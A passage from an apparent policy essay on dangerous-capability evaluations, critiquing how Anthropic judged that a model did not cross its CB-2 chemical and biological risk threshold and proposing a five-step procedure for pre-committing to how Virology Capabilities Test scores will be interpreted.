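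If a model lets general biologists do a specialist's work, it may be close to replacing the scarce experts that CB-2 is concerned with. But there were only five teams, and all of them had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model contributed to their success. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which suggests that it helped but is much weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that didn't have it.

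Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but criticised how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The decision may have depended on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that human participants in the RNA design test had two to ten times more resources than the model, so the model might have scored higher with more. This second criticism probably matters less, because the model had already passed Anthropic's mark and Anthropic did not treat a pass as decisive.

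Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside organisations a near-final version to assess other risks. Readers can't check an expert's judgement of a conversation they have never seen in the way they can recalculate a test score from the individual results. An independent assessor with access to the unpublished material could have checked whether Anthropic's conclusion was reasonable.

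Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the threshold, but it is modestly less confident in that conclusion because the red-teamers used a helpful-only version rather than the final model. Despite that conclusion, it has also restricted access to some of the model's dual-use biology capabilities.

### A procedure for using the score

Developers could avoid some disputes by deciding how they will interpret a result before they see it. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead requires "a compelling argument" about the risk. This lets Anthropic consider unexpected evidence but also makes an inconvenient score easier to explain away.

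A better procedure would have five steps:

1. **Fix the version.** The developer records which release of the VCT it will use, which version of the model it will test, and the answer format, tools, reasoning settings and number of runs. The Mythos 5.1 system card shows why this is useful. One passage states that all the evaluations used the final snapshot, while another states that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only one.
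2. **Fix the threshold.** The developer explains why it chose that number and how it will treat a score whose margin of error includes it.
3. **Report image and text scores separately.** SecureBio charted the GPT-5.5 version's results on the full VCT and on the text-only subset. Developers should also give the score on the image questions alone, so that readers don't have to work it out.
4. **Report refusals.** Readers need the number of refusals, the raw score and the score on the questions the model answered. If the model refuses more than a few questions, the developer should repeat the test with a helpful-only version.
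5. **State which result would change the decision.** This includes results that would lead the developer to add safeguards, run an uplift study or delay the release.

Suppose a small developer expects its new model to know little virology. Before running VCT-V2, it commits to adding safeguards unless the upper end of the model's margin of error is below 10% on both the image and the text-only questions. The 10% threshold is invented for this example, but it is about twice what novices scored on the first version of the VCT with only the internet. Under this commitment, the developer would not have to add safeguards if the model scored 5% on both sets of questions, but it would at 7%, because the upper ends of the margins would be about 11% and 12%.

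A developer of a leading model may find that no plausible VCT score would change its release decision, as was probably true of Claude Opus 5. The score should then count for very little, and the developer should put more effort into gathering evidence that could change the decision.
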